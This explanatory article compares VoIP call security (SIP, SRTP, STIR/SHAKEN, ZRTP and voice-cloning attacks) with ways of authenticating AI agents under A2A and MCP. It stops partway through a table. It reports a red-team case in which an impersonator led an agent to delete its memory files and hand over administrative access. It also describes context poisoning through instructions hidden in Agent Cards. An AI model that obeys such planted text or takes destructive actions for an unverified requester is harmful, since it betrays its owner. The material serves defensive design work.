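# Authenticating AI agents in a shared session: what SRTP and VoIP security offer as a template

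## What a VoIP call and an agent session each have to protect

Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) carries phone calls over the internet by splitting speech into data packets. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published ways for the ends of a call to check who is on the line, encrypt the audio and protect the messages that control the call. AI agents now exchange messages on behalf of different people and companies, and they have a similar problem. Each must identify the other agents present, keep strangers from reading the traffic, and tell which agent sent what. Engineers have worked on the telephone version of this problem for more than twenty years, so their standards are an obvious place to look for a template, though how well it fits depends on how closely an agent session resembles a call.

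### The parts of an internet call

A call starts with signalling, the non-audio messages that set up, change and end it. The usual signalling protocol is the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). Rosenberg (2002), in *SIP*, defines a session broadly, as an exchange of data between an association of participants, and gives the protocol five jobs: finding the other party's device, checking whether that party is willing to talk, determining which media the device can handle, setting up the session, and managing it afterwards, including transfers and hanging up.

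The standard's worked example is a call from Alice to Bob. Alice's software phone does not know where Bob's phone is, so it sends an INVITE message to her domain's proxy, a server that forwards requests for others. That proxy finds the proxy for Bob's domain, which looks up the current network address of Bob's phone and passes the INVITE on. Bob's phone rings and sends a "ringing" response back along the chain, then an OK when Bob picks up. The two phones then communicate directly. Alice's phone acknowledges the OK, audio flows, and Bob's phone eventually sends BYE to end the call. The proxies see the set-up messages, but in this example the audio does not pass through them.

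SIP messages describe the audio using a separate format, the Session Description Protocol (SDP). An SDP description lists details such as the type of media and the codec (the method for coding sound as bits). The SIP message carries this description like an email carries an attachment. One side makes an offer in SDP and the other answers it.

The audio travels in packets of the Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP). In the first example in the IETF's 2003 *RTP* standard, each conference participant's program sends sound in pieces of about 20 milliseconds, each preceded by a short header. The header identifies the encoding and the source of the stream, and it carries a timestamp and a sequence number. Networks lose, delay and reorder packets, and RTP itself does not fix this. The receiver uses the timestamps and sequence numbers to put the pieces back in order, play them at the right pace and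 estimate how many went missing.

The RTP Control Protocol (RTCP) runs alongside RTP. Each program periodically sends the others a report on how well it is receiving the current speaker, along with its user's name, which the program supplies itself. It sends a BYE packet when it leaves. The standard also provides for relays, servers that forward traffic between participants. A mixer combines several voices into one stream, for instance for people on a slow connection, so it has to process the audio. A translator forwards each stream with its source identifier intact.

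The Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP) is the protected form of RTP and RTCP; it encrypts and authenticates each packet of audio or video. *Framework for Establishing a Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP) Security Context* (Fischl, Tschofenig and Rescorla, 2010) describes one way to get the keys SRTP needs. In this method, DTLS-SRTP, the two endpoints run a handshake directly with each other, on the path the audio will take. The signalling carries only what each side needs to check the other's half of the handshake. The VoIP "template" is therefore a set of parts that accumulated over the years, and for a long time no single document told engineers how to combine them into a confidential call. The SIP Forum's *Best Practices for Securing RTP Media Signaled with SIP* addresses that gap.

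### Keys, signatures and certificates

SRTP protects its packets with symmetric keys. A symmetric key is one secret that both encrypts and decrypts, so everyone who is meant to read the traffic must hold a copy. With a key pair, the owner keeps the private key secret and gives the matching public key to anyone. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

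A certificate is a file that links a public key to a name, and it is usually signed by an authority that vouches for the link. Fischl and colleagues instead let endpoints generate and sign their own certificates, which only carry the key and prove nothing about the name.

A hash is a short digest of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same digest. An endpoint can send the hash of its certificate (the certificate fingerprint) in its SDP, and the other side can check it against the certificate presented in the handshake.

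An authentication tag is a short value computed from a message and a symmetric key. A receiver with the same key repeats the computation, and a match shows that someone who holds the key made the message. This identifies the sender if only two parties hold the key, but when three or more hold it, any of them could have produced the tag, which causes much of the difficulty with group sessions.

Encryption can also be hop-by-hop or end-to-end. Hop-by-hop encryption covers each network link separately, so every relay can read the content before encrypting it again for the next link. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants can decrypt the content. SIP's secure mode is hop-by-hop. It guarantees Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages, for signalling as far as the callee's domain, and protection over the last stretch depends on that domain's policy. Fischl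 and colleagues credit this mode with some protection against attackers who do not control a signalling server on the path, but it offers little against those who do.

### Agents, A2A and MCP

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to send messages and take actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. According to *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), an agent differs from an ordinary program because it decides while running which actions to take, which tools to use and which other agents to work with. The document is an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard. It is dated May 2026 and expires on 23 November 2026.

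Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for messages between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026). In the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that requests work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. The server publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, abilities, addresses and login requirements. The server's operator may sign the card. A client reads the card, picks an address and sends a message. The server either answers immediately or opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. The server returns the task's output as an artifact, such as a document. The client does not see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

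Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Granados, 2026). It connects AI applications to outside systems such as databases and calendars. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. A single job often needs both, because an agent that accepts a task over A2A may call several tools over MCP to finish it.

For example, a buyer, a supplier and a carrier might each run an agent to arrange a delivery together. The buyer's agent sends the order and the address, the supplier's agent proposes a collection time, and the carrier's agent quotes a price. Their messages pass through a relay that none of the three companies owns. Reddy and colleagues allow for this kind of set-up, which they call brokered communication, where an intermediary agent or a coordination service stands between the parties.

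### How far the parts match

| In a call | In an agent session |
|---|---|
| SIP and SDP find the other party and settle the terms | The Agent Card and the first request find the agent and open the work |
| RTP carries the audio | Task messages and artifacts carry the content |
| RTCP carries reception reports, names and departures | Status updates and cancellations carry the state of the work |

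Discovery is fairly similar in the two systems. SIP locates Bob's phone through his domain, and an A2A client can fetch an Agent Card from a fixed path on the server's domain. SDP lists the media that an endpoint offers, and the card lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference. The client uses the first interface it supports. Ringing lets Bob refuse a call before the conversation starts, but A2A has no equivalent step. The client's first message is already the request for work, so the server can reject the task only after reading it.

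The content differs more. A listener barely notices the loss of 20 milliseconds of sound, and a packet that arrives too late is useless. A message in the delivery example may hold the address or the price, and its effect can last for days. If the supplier's agent receives the same order twice and acts on both copies, the buyer gets two deliveries. The A2A Project requires servers to deliver updates in the order in which they arose, which RTP does not do. It allows agents to detect duplicates by message identifier but does not require them to.

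RTCP is the weakest match. It mainly reports quality and who is present, and the IETF never meant it to cover everything an application needs for control. Cancelling an A2A task is closer to SIP's BYE than to a reception report. A2A also has no separate control channel. A task's update stream carries both results and status changes on one connection, and Reddy and colleagues likewise class a control signal as one kind of message. One layer of protection can therefore cover both, but an attacker who can forge a result in that stream can probably forge a status change too.

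A call has a start, an end and some notion of who is on it. The closest equivalent in A2A is a context identifier, a string normally chosen by the server that groups tasks and messages into one conversation between a client and a server. It does not list members, and three agents that want to talk as a group would have to build the group out of these two-party conversations. Under the RTP standard, three people share one session if everyone gets every reception report, but are in three two-party sessions if each sends reports only to the speaker concerned. Reddy and colleagues ask for future agent protocols to support many-to-many messages in a group that members can join and leave. The IETF already has a standard for the keys of such a group, Messaging Layer Security (MLS), though its designers did not have A2A in mind.

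MCP has moved further from the telephone model. Its clients and servers used to open with a handshake and could then share a session identifier. The 28 July 2026 release removed both, according to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version, client name and list of capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. To keep state between calls, an application passes an explicit reference from one to the next.

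This matters for security because DTLS-SRTP endpoints verify each other in a handshake at the start, and the resulting keys protect every later packet. Without a protocol-level session, each request has to include its own evidence of who sent it. The A2A Project also requires a server to authenticate every incoming request, so in this respect both agent protocols look more like the web than a phone call.

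### Three attackers and three questions

Most people picture the attacker as an outsider on the network who holds none of the keys but can copy, alter, inject or block packets. Encrypting and authenticating every link protects against most of these attacks, and the A2A Project requires encrypted connections in production. The outsider can still block traffic and can usually see which machines are communicating and when.

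A relay is harder to deal with because hop-by-hop encryption ends at the relay. In the delivery example, the relay could read the carrier's price, or change the address and send the goods elsewhere. Some relays have a good reason to read what they forward. An RTP mixer has to handle the sound to combine it, and Reddy and colleagues describe a mediator that translates between protocols and checks whether an agent has permission for what it requests. An agent can also become an unplanned relay by passing work along. The A2A Project warns that credentials sent inside messages along a chain of agents become visible to every agent in the chain. It recommends binding these credentials to the agent that requested them, and encrypting any that contain sensitive information so that only that agent can read them.

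An admitted participant has passed all the checks and holds the session's keys. If the three companies' agents share one symmetric key, the carrier's agent can write "the goods are ready" in the supplier's name, and the buyer's agent will find the authentication tag valid. A participant can also do harm under its own name. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes context poisoning, in which an Agent Card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model of whichever agent reads the card. Signing the card does not prevent this if the signer wrote the instructions.

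Three questions follow for any session, on the phone or between agents: who is in it, who can read it, and who sent each message? A good two-party call answers all three at once, but a session can answer one without answering the others. The best practices that the SIP Forum hosts include opportunistic security, which can encrypt a call without first establishing who is at the other end. An eavesdropper then hears nothing, but the caller may be confiding in an impostor. The buyer's agent might know exactly which companies are in the session while a relay reads every price. Even with the relay shut out, the agent might be unable to tell whether the supplier or the carrier sent the collection time.

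## How participants are verified on a VoIP call

SRTP alone cannot show Alice that the person on the other end of a call is Bob. Its authentication tags and the DTLS-SRTP handshake prove only that the other end holds certain keys, and an interceptor can sign its own certificate with Bob's name on it. A separate mechanism has to link the keys to a person or company. Engineers have published four ways to do this: a telephone provider signs a statement about the caller, a website confirms its user's identity, the two people compare a short code by voice, or the phone uses data saved from earlier calls to recognize the other party.

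### A provider signs for the caller

*Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson and Wendt, 2018) defines SIP Identity, a mechanism that uses a SIP header to carry a signature and a reference to the signer's credentials. The caller's provider checks that the call comes from its own customer, signs a small token called a PASSporT, and adds it to the INVITE. The callee's provider fetches the signer's certificate, checks that a chain of certificates links it to a trusted authority, and verifies the signature. A draft of the PASSporT standard by Wendt lets either the caller's device or a server in the network create the token.

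Phone companies in the United States use a version called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is the IETF working group that wrote the protocols, and SHAKEN is the industry specification for using them. A SHAKEN token, of which DIDHub's *RFC 8224 (Authenticated Identity in SIP)* prints a sample, has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| typ | The type of token, "passport" |
| alg | The signature algorithm |
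| ppt | The variant of PASSporT, "shaken" |
| x5u | The web address of the signer's certificate |
| orig | The calling number |
| dest | The number called |
| iat | The time of signing, which exposes a token copied from an old call |
| attest | The attestation level: A, B or C |
| origid | A code for the source of the call, which helps investigators trace it |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, gives the criteria for the three levels in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). A provider may give a call an A if it put the call onto the internet-based network, can identify the customer through a direct relationship, and has verified the customer's right to use the number. It gives a B if it meets the first two conditions but not the third. A C covers everything else, such as a call that arrives through an international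 gateway from a caller the provider does not know. The level describes what the provider knows, so a fraudster's call from a properly registered number can qualify for an A.

The provider only signs the call information, although the FCC describes this as "encrypting" it, so anyone who handles the INVITE can read it. The token authenticates the caller but not whoever answers. To authenticate the person answering, Fischl and colleagues use a signed request in the opposite direction, which they recommend when a call reaches someone other than the person dialled. The fields above also contain no certificate fingerprint, so the token does not tie the caller to an encryption key. This makes possible an unknown key-share attack, in which a victim shares a key with one party while believing they share it with another.

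The callee has to trust both the provider that signed the call and the system that lets providers sign. In the US, a Governance Authority sets the policies, a Policy Administrator decides which providers may apply for certificates, and 11 approved certification authorities issue them. The Governance Authority can have a provider's permission revoked. Many authorised providers were removed and added in 2025 after FCC enforcement and other orders, according to the Governance Authority's report on that year (STI-GA, 2026).

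### Whether signing reduced fraud

Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic presidential primary, Steve Kramer placed robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged people not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a political operative who had no connection with Kramer, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls at level A. The cryptography worked as designed, but Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers without checking it.

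Honest providers can also lack the information they need to verify a caller. A company may get its numbers from one provider and place its calls through another, and the second provider cannot see who holds the numbers. Or the company may buy its service from a reseller, so the provider that signs the call knows only the reseller. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap" and believes fraudsters use it to hide.

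Several organisations have sent the FCC figures on wrong attestations. The American Bankers Association and others examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B attestation. Transaction Network Services, a call-analytics company, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain top-tier carriers had given an A to about 8% of their calls from such numbers, while the other carriers had given an A to 57% of theirs. These filers have an interest in the rules, but they all report attestations that were too high, and the Governance Authority's own 2024 report acknowledged the problem.

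A call's attestation level still gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls made up 1.6% of calls signed at level A, 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its data come from hundreds of providers that use its products. Because most signed calls get an A, that level accounts for about two-fifths of the signed robocalls in the data. Among the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of calls had an A. A phone that displayed a tick for every A would therefore mislead people fairly often.

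Many calls arrive unsigned. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival in August 2026, the highest share it had seen, up from 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Its separate figures for attestation levels A, B and C add up to only 47.5%, so the 54.8% total is approximate. Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed and verified in 2025, against 17.5% between smaller ones.

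The main technical cause is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses even one traditional telephone link loses its token. *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a TransNexus summary of 13 submissions to the FCC, counts eight that blame such links and five that blame improper A-level attestations. In its own submission, TransNexus alleges that some providers deliberately route calls over old links to hide who signed them. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes an industry proposal to send the token separately over the internet while the call takes the old route.

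Signing seems to have made numbers harder to fake without doing much to stop the callers who faked them, and it is hard to say whether these measures reduced fraud. The FCC received 53,763 complaints alleging deceptive caller ID in 2020, 57,075 in 2021 and 29,180 in 2024. These complaints fell 46% over the whole period, while complaints about sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call list fell only 21%. Fake numbers may well have become less common, but complaints are a poor measure of calls, and the FCC was also fining callers and changing its call-blocking rules in those years. *Robocalls* (2026) cites research that found STIR/SHAKEN had failed to reduce the volume of robocalls. It could not fully authenticate calls that came from abroad or crossed older circuits, and robocallers had adapted.

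The FCC's May 2026 proposals are meant to address these weaknesses. They would write the three levels into federal rules, bar providers from accepting unsigned SIP calls, and require the provider that directly serves the caller to choose the level.

### A website vouches for the user

WebRTC, the standard for calls inside a web browser, has an optional feature that lets a website where the user already has an account confirm the user's identity. Alice's browser loads a small program from that site, the identity provider, and passes it the fingerprint of her certificate. The provider returns an identity assertion, a signed statement linking her account to that fingerprint. Bob's browser then checks the assertion with the same provider and shows him her name.

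Bob has to trust the identity provider and his own browser, but not the site that runs the call. The check fails if the provider confirms a false identity or if someone steals Alice's account. Few people have been able to use this check. Mozilla built it into Firefox, but Google and Apple shipped WebRTC in Chrome and Safari without it, so no calling site could depend on it. Most people who make calls in a browser trust the site to connect them to the right person.

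### Two people read a code aloud

*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) describes a method that needs no outside authority. The two phones agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each then combines its secret with the other's public value, which gives both the same key. Someone who only listens to the exchange cannot compute the key.

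An interceptor, usually called Mallory, can run one key exchange with Alice and another with Bob, then decrypt everything from one side and re-encrypt it for the other. Alice and Bob would then hold different keys without knowing it. To detect this, ZRTP has each phone compute a short string from its key exchange and display it, and the two people read their strings to each other. If Mallory is in the middle, the strings will almost certainly differ.

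The string is often two words, each from a list of 256. That gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, or 16 bits, so the chance that Mallory's two exchanges produce the same string is one in 65,536. A 20-bit string lowers the chance to about one in a million.

These odds hold only if Mallory cannot see both callers' public values before choosing her own. Otherwise she could search for values that made the strings match, since a computer can try 65,536 possibilities almost instantly. ZRTP prevents this by having one phone send a hash of its public value before it sees the other's. The hash commits the phone to that value without revealing it, and Mallory has to commit in the same way, before she can work out what the strings will be. Each guess then requires a live call, and nearly every failed guess would leave the two people reading different words to each other. After 100 calls her chance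 of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^100, or about 0.15%, and she would need around 45,000 calls for an even chance.

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob compare the strings and can recognise each other's voices. The comparison gives two strangers little protection, because Mallory can read out the expected words in her own voice.

### Imitated and cloned voices

In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) tested whether an attacker could also fool people who know the victim's voice. They built two attacks. The reordering attack cuts up recordings of the victim and rejoins the pieces into a new string. It suits digits best, since people often say phone numbers and postcodes aloud. The morphing attack converts another voice into the victim's, and needed only 50 recorded sentences, less than three minutes of speech.

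They then asked 30 people to judge the results in an online survey. For each question, a participant listened to three sentences from one speaker, then to two recordings of strings, and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers split the "maybe" answers evenly between yes and no.

| Recording | Accepted as the known speaker |
|---|---|
| The real speaker, with different background noise | 55% |
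| A different person | 18% |
| A morphed voice | 51% |
| Reordered pieces of the real voice | 78% |

The participants usually noticed a plain substitute but did no better than guessing when the voice was morphed. They also rejected the real speaker 45% of the time, so the results reflect how poorly people recognise a voice from a few words at least as much as how good the imitations were. The study is also limited because the participants had only just learned the voices, most were not native speakers of English, and nobody had told them that the test was about security. A person listening for a spouse's voice might do better, but Shirvanian and Saxena expected real callers to do worse because they would be occupied with the call.

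The attack software had to find the string in live audio before replacing it, but it was fast enough to be practical. Finding the string took 1.63 seconds on average with digits and three-second pieces of sound, and added no delay. With a list of 256 words, it took 4.5 seconds, which a caller might notice as a pause. Video gave callers little extra protection. When the researchers replaced the spoken string in a video, only two participants noticed that the lips did not match.

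On a conference call, Mallory can also join as an ordinary member. Her device then shows the same string as everyone else's, so participants must count the people in the group as well as compare strings. Shirvanian and Saxena point out that Mallory could announce a higher number in the leader's voice, which takes one forged digit, but they did not test this attack separately.

Voice cloning has improved greatly since then. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's in about 80% of cases. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised the artificial ones only about 60% of the time. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which cloned voices sounded as realistic as human recordings.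 However, in a preregistered study by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people told real voices from AI voices significantly better than chance.

Telling a real voice from a clone at better than chance is still far too weak a safeguard here. A 16-bit string limits Mallory to one chance in 65,536 only if she cannot imitate Bob's voice. If Alice would accept a clone of his voice four times out of five, Mallory can have the clone read whatever string Alice's phone displays, and a longer string would not help. The 80% figure comes from recordings, not live calls between friends, so it does not give Mallory's actual success rate. Even a much lower rate would make the voice the weakest part of the check.

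### The phone remembers the other party

ZRTP has a fallback, called key continuity, for callers who skip reading the short authentication string aloud. After a call, each phone keeps some secret material from the exchange and mixes it into the key for the next call with the same party. An attacker who was absent from the first call does not have this material. If she tries to intercept a later call, the stored secrets do not match, and the phones can warn the users.

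DTLS-SRTP can support a similar check with certificates. Fischl and colleagues do not require an endpoint to generate a new certificate for each session, so if a phone keeps its certificate, others can recognise its fingerprint on the next call.

Key continuity works without a trusted provider, but callers have to trust that nobody intercepted their first call. If Mallory intercepted that call and every call since, both phones have stored key material from her and will detect no mismatch. A match also shows only that the other end is the same as before, so callers need another way to confirm whose phone it is. False alarms are possible too, because if Bob replaces his phone or erases its memory, Alice's phone detects the same mismatch that an attack would cause. People who get this warning several times for harmless reasons will probably start to ignore it.

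### What carries over to agents

Provider signatures carry over to agents most directly because software can check them without a person listening. In the delivery example, the carrier could sign a statement that an agent works for it, and the buyer's agent could verify the signature before sending an address. Experience with STIR/SHAKEN suggests that the buyer may not know what the signer checked, and that the signature may not survive every relay. The first problem could arise when an agent joins through a reseller or another company's platform, since the platform may know its customer but not that customer's principal. Agents' own credentials address some of these problems.

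Key continuity also carries over to agents, and in one respect it suits them better than people. A program can compare the full fingerprint every time, while people may get bored and skip the check. The first contact is still unprotected, though, and operators may change an agent's keys whenever they move or restart it. The other agents then need a way to tell a routine key change from an impostor.

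Verification by voice on a phone call assumed that Mallory could not alter what a human speaker said. This protection does not carry over to agents, because any program can use the same synthetic voice. Agents also have no need for short strings, since they can compare a complete hash as easily as two words. But if they send the hash through the same relay that Mallory controls, she can replace it with the one that each side expects.

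## Giving an AI agent an identity that others can check

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. Each agent had its own files and email account, and talked with people on the chat service Discord. In the eighth case study, a tester kept asking one agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the tester to its owner, Chris. The tester then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, and Ash checked the ID.

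Next the tester opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. It began preparing to shut down the system. It also followed the tester's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description, and the tester was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

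This is one test of one agent, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work. It worked here because Ash could compare two IDs within a channel but had no lasting record of which ID belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, which would help on Discord but not on other platforms. An agent that deals with strangers across several systems needs names that stay the same everywhere and that an impostor cannot simply type in. The impostor here was a person, but another agent could have sent the same messages.

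### Why an agent has no face or voice

People recognise each other by bodies that stay roughly the same and that nobody can duplicate. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find nothing equivalent in AI agents. An operator can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run many copies at once. The same model can answer the same question differently, so its style is not a reliable signature. Many agents also keep no memory between conversations. If an operator restarts an agent with new instructions, whether it is still the same agent depends on what the operator calls it.

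An agent's identity is therefore something somebody assigns, and the word "identity" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate the trained model, the agent (a model set up with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running program on one machine) and the authority that a principal has delegated. In the delivery example, the buyer mainly needs to know which company the carrier's agent works for and whether it may quote a price. If the agent crashes halfway through, the buyer may also want to know whether its replacement has the same instructions. One credential rarely proves all of this, and proving which model is running is a separate problem.

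If an operator copies an agent together with its private key, both copies pass every check under the same name. Security hardware that never releases the key can prevent this, but few of the methods below require it.

### Five kinds of credential

| Credential | Who issues it | What its name refers to | How it ends | Between organisations with no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service that the agent calls | An account with that service | The service cancels it | Works only where the operator already has an account |
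| Workload certificate | An identity system, usually the operator's own | A running program | It expires unless the issuer renews it | Works only if the other side already trusts the issuer |
| OAuth token | An authorisation server | A permission, and the software that received it | It expires, or the server withdraws it | Works only if the service trusts that server |
| Signed Agent Card | The agent's operator | A product or service on offer | The operator replaces the card or retires the signing key | Anyone can read it, but needs a reason to trust the signing key |
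| did:key | Nobody; the agent's software creates it | A key | Nobody can revoke it | Works, but proves only control of the key |

An API key is a long string of characters that a service gives to a customer, whose software sends it with each request. It takes minutes to set up and may be good enough for one agent that uses one service. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities.

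*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft proposal dated July 2026, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because a key works for anyone who holds it. No cryptography ties the key to a particular agent. The key also does not identify its holder, usually lasts a long time, and is hard for operators to replace. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a key tends to give access to everything a service offers and that people leave keys in configuration files and logs.

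Suppose the buyer runs three agents that share one key to the supplier's ordering service, and the key leaks. The supplier cannot tell a thief's orders from real ones, or one agent's orders from another's, and cancelling the key cuts off all three. Some people instead give an agent their own password, which is worse because the service then cannot distinguish the agent from its user. NIST expects people to keep doing this with consumer agents until connecting them securely is also easy.

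### Certificates for running programs

Large companies already have to identify thousands of programs, or workloads, that constantly start and stop. Many use the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) to do it. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is turning the same approach into internet standards. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as another workload and give it exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID such as `spiffe://carrier.example/quotes`. Here, `carrier.example` is the trust domain, the set of systems under one authority, and `/quotes` identifies the program.

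When the operator starts the agent, a provisioning service checks evidence about it, such as which software is running and on which machine. If the evidence satisfies the operator's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential that links the ID to a public key. Before the credential expires, the service can check the agent again and issue a new one.

Short-lived credentials largely replace revocation. To shut an agent out, the operator stops renewing its credential. A stolen copy works until it expires, so a one-hour lifetime allows up to an hour of misuse. This suits agents that exist for one job, because nobody has to remember to cancel their credentials afterwards.

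An agent and the other party can each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The certificates identify only the two ends of that connection, and one of those may be a relay. For traffic that passes through relays, Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways to attach proof to the request itself. In one, the agent signs a small token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier, much as a STIR/SHAKEN token contains the number called and the time. In the other, the agent signs parts of the web request, including a hash of the content. The receiver has to check these details, because if it accepts signed requests outside their intended context, an attacker can capture a genuine request and resend it.

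The draft also forbids giving the language model any access to the credentials. A model reads text from strangers, and a cleverly worded message could cause it to reveal a secret, so ordinary software around the model should hold the key and do the signing. This protects the key, but if a message tricks the model into accepting a bad price, the software will still sign the acceptance. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that workload identity authenticates the container but does not guarantee what the program inside will do next.

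They still rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature option for authentication. The main obstacle in a shared session is the trust domain. The buyer's software can check the carrier's certificate only if it already has the carrier's authority keys and the buyer has decided to accept them. Three companies with a contract can arrange this in advance, but an agent that has just found a new carrier online cannot.

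The problem is harder when the agent runs on somebody else's platform, because the platform controls the machine but the agent acts for the customer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August 2026 Internet-Draft written at Anthropic, addresses this case. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and it signs for the agent through an issuer reserved for that customer. A receiving service sets up trust in the issuer once. The separate issuers should help with the reseller problem that weakened STIR/SHAKEN, since the service can tell one customer's agents from another's. However, the service still relies on the platform to know who its customers are.

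### Permission to act for someone

A workload certificate identifies a program but does not show that anyone allowed it to act. OAuth 2.0 was designed to grant that permission. A user logs in to an authorisation server, so the agent never receives the password, and approves a limited request, such as letting the agent read the company's orders but not change them. The server gives the agent an access token, which the agent sends to the service that holds the orders. The service checks who issued the token, what it permits and when it expires.

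Anyone who steals an ordinary OAuth token can use it, as with an API key. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a key pair. The agent has to sign each request with its private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but longer chains badly. The carrier's agent might pass route planning to a second agent, which asks a third for traffic data. Each should receive no more authority than the agent before it had. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another August Internet-Draft, points out that often only the issuer's policy enforces this limit, so an outside company cannot verify it from the token. That company must also judge authority issued under another organisation's rules, usually without an agreement between the two about the task.

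Kasselman and colleagues combine the two methods, using a workload credential to authenticate the agent and OAuth to carry the authority that its principal delegated. This is probably the most practical choice for the three companies in the delivery example, because they know each other and can agree beforehand on whose servers to trust.

### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

An A2A client may start with only an Agent Card. A signature protects the card's contents from tampering, so the card is useful for finding an agent. It is weak proof of who is answering, because the card can be public and an impostor can present an exact copy. The client therefore also has to authenticate the server at the address on the card. The agent that requests the work does not need a card, so this method may leave that agent unidentified.

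A genuine card can also be misleading. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent took over task allocation through what it advertised in its card, without having to impersonate anyone. A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, so a signed card works best alongside one of the credentials above.

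### A name made from a key

Every method so far needs an issuer that the other side trusts. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium, let the holder create a name without asking anyone. The simplest kind is did:key, in which the name is just the public key written as text. With the common signature scheme Ed25519, an agent's software makes one as follows:

1. It generates a key pair. The public key is 32 bytes long.
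2. It puts two bytes in front to mark the type of key.
3. It converts the 34 bytes into letters and digits, using an alphabet of 58 characters that leaves out easily confused ones such as 0 and O. It adds a "z" to mark this encoding.
4. It puts "did:key:" in front.

The result is 56 characters long and begins with did:key:z6Mk. Another agent reverses the steps to recover the public key, then sends a random number and asks the first agent to sign it. If the signature is valid, the first agent controls the matching private key. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old signature.

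This works between strangers and needs no registry, fee or network lookup. Nobody can use another agent's name without that agent's private key, and a program can easily compare the name with a key used elsewhere in the session. An agent that had stored its owner's did:key and required a signature would not have mistaken someone with a changed display name for its owner.

However, the name doesn't show who holds it or whether they work for the carrier, and a fraudster can create thousands of such names in seconds. The buyer therefore has to learn the right name from a source it trusts, not through a relay that Mallory might control.

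An operator also cannot replace the key behind a did:key without changing the name, and has no registry in which to report a theft. Anyone who steals the key can pass as the agent indefinitely, and the operator can only warn everyone who might still accept the key. This matters little for an agent that creates a new name for each job, but it is a serious drawback for one that customers expect to recognise for years.

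Other kinds of DID keep the current key in a registry, so the operator can replace it. The holder can also collect verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it, such as the carrier's confirmation that it owns the agent. These supply information that a bare key lacks. Although the DID itself doesn't need a central authority, the buyer still depends on one or more issuers for this information and has to decide which ones to believe. In AgentDID, the agent doing the checking keeps a list of trusted issuers.

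### What AgentDID measured

AgentDID is one of the few such designs with measurements. Xu and colleagues store each agent's identifier and keys in a registry on the Ethereum blockchain. When two agents meet, the first sends a random number, and the second returns it in a signed message with its credentials. The first agent looks up the public key on the blockchain, verifies the signatures and checks that it trusts the credentials' issuers. It then asks the second agent to summarise a text and use two tools, to test whether that agent is ready to work. Finally, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far to confirm that neither has lost part of it.

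| Step | Result |
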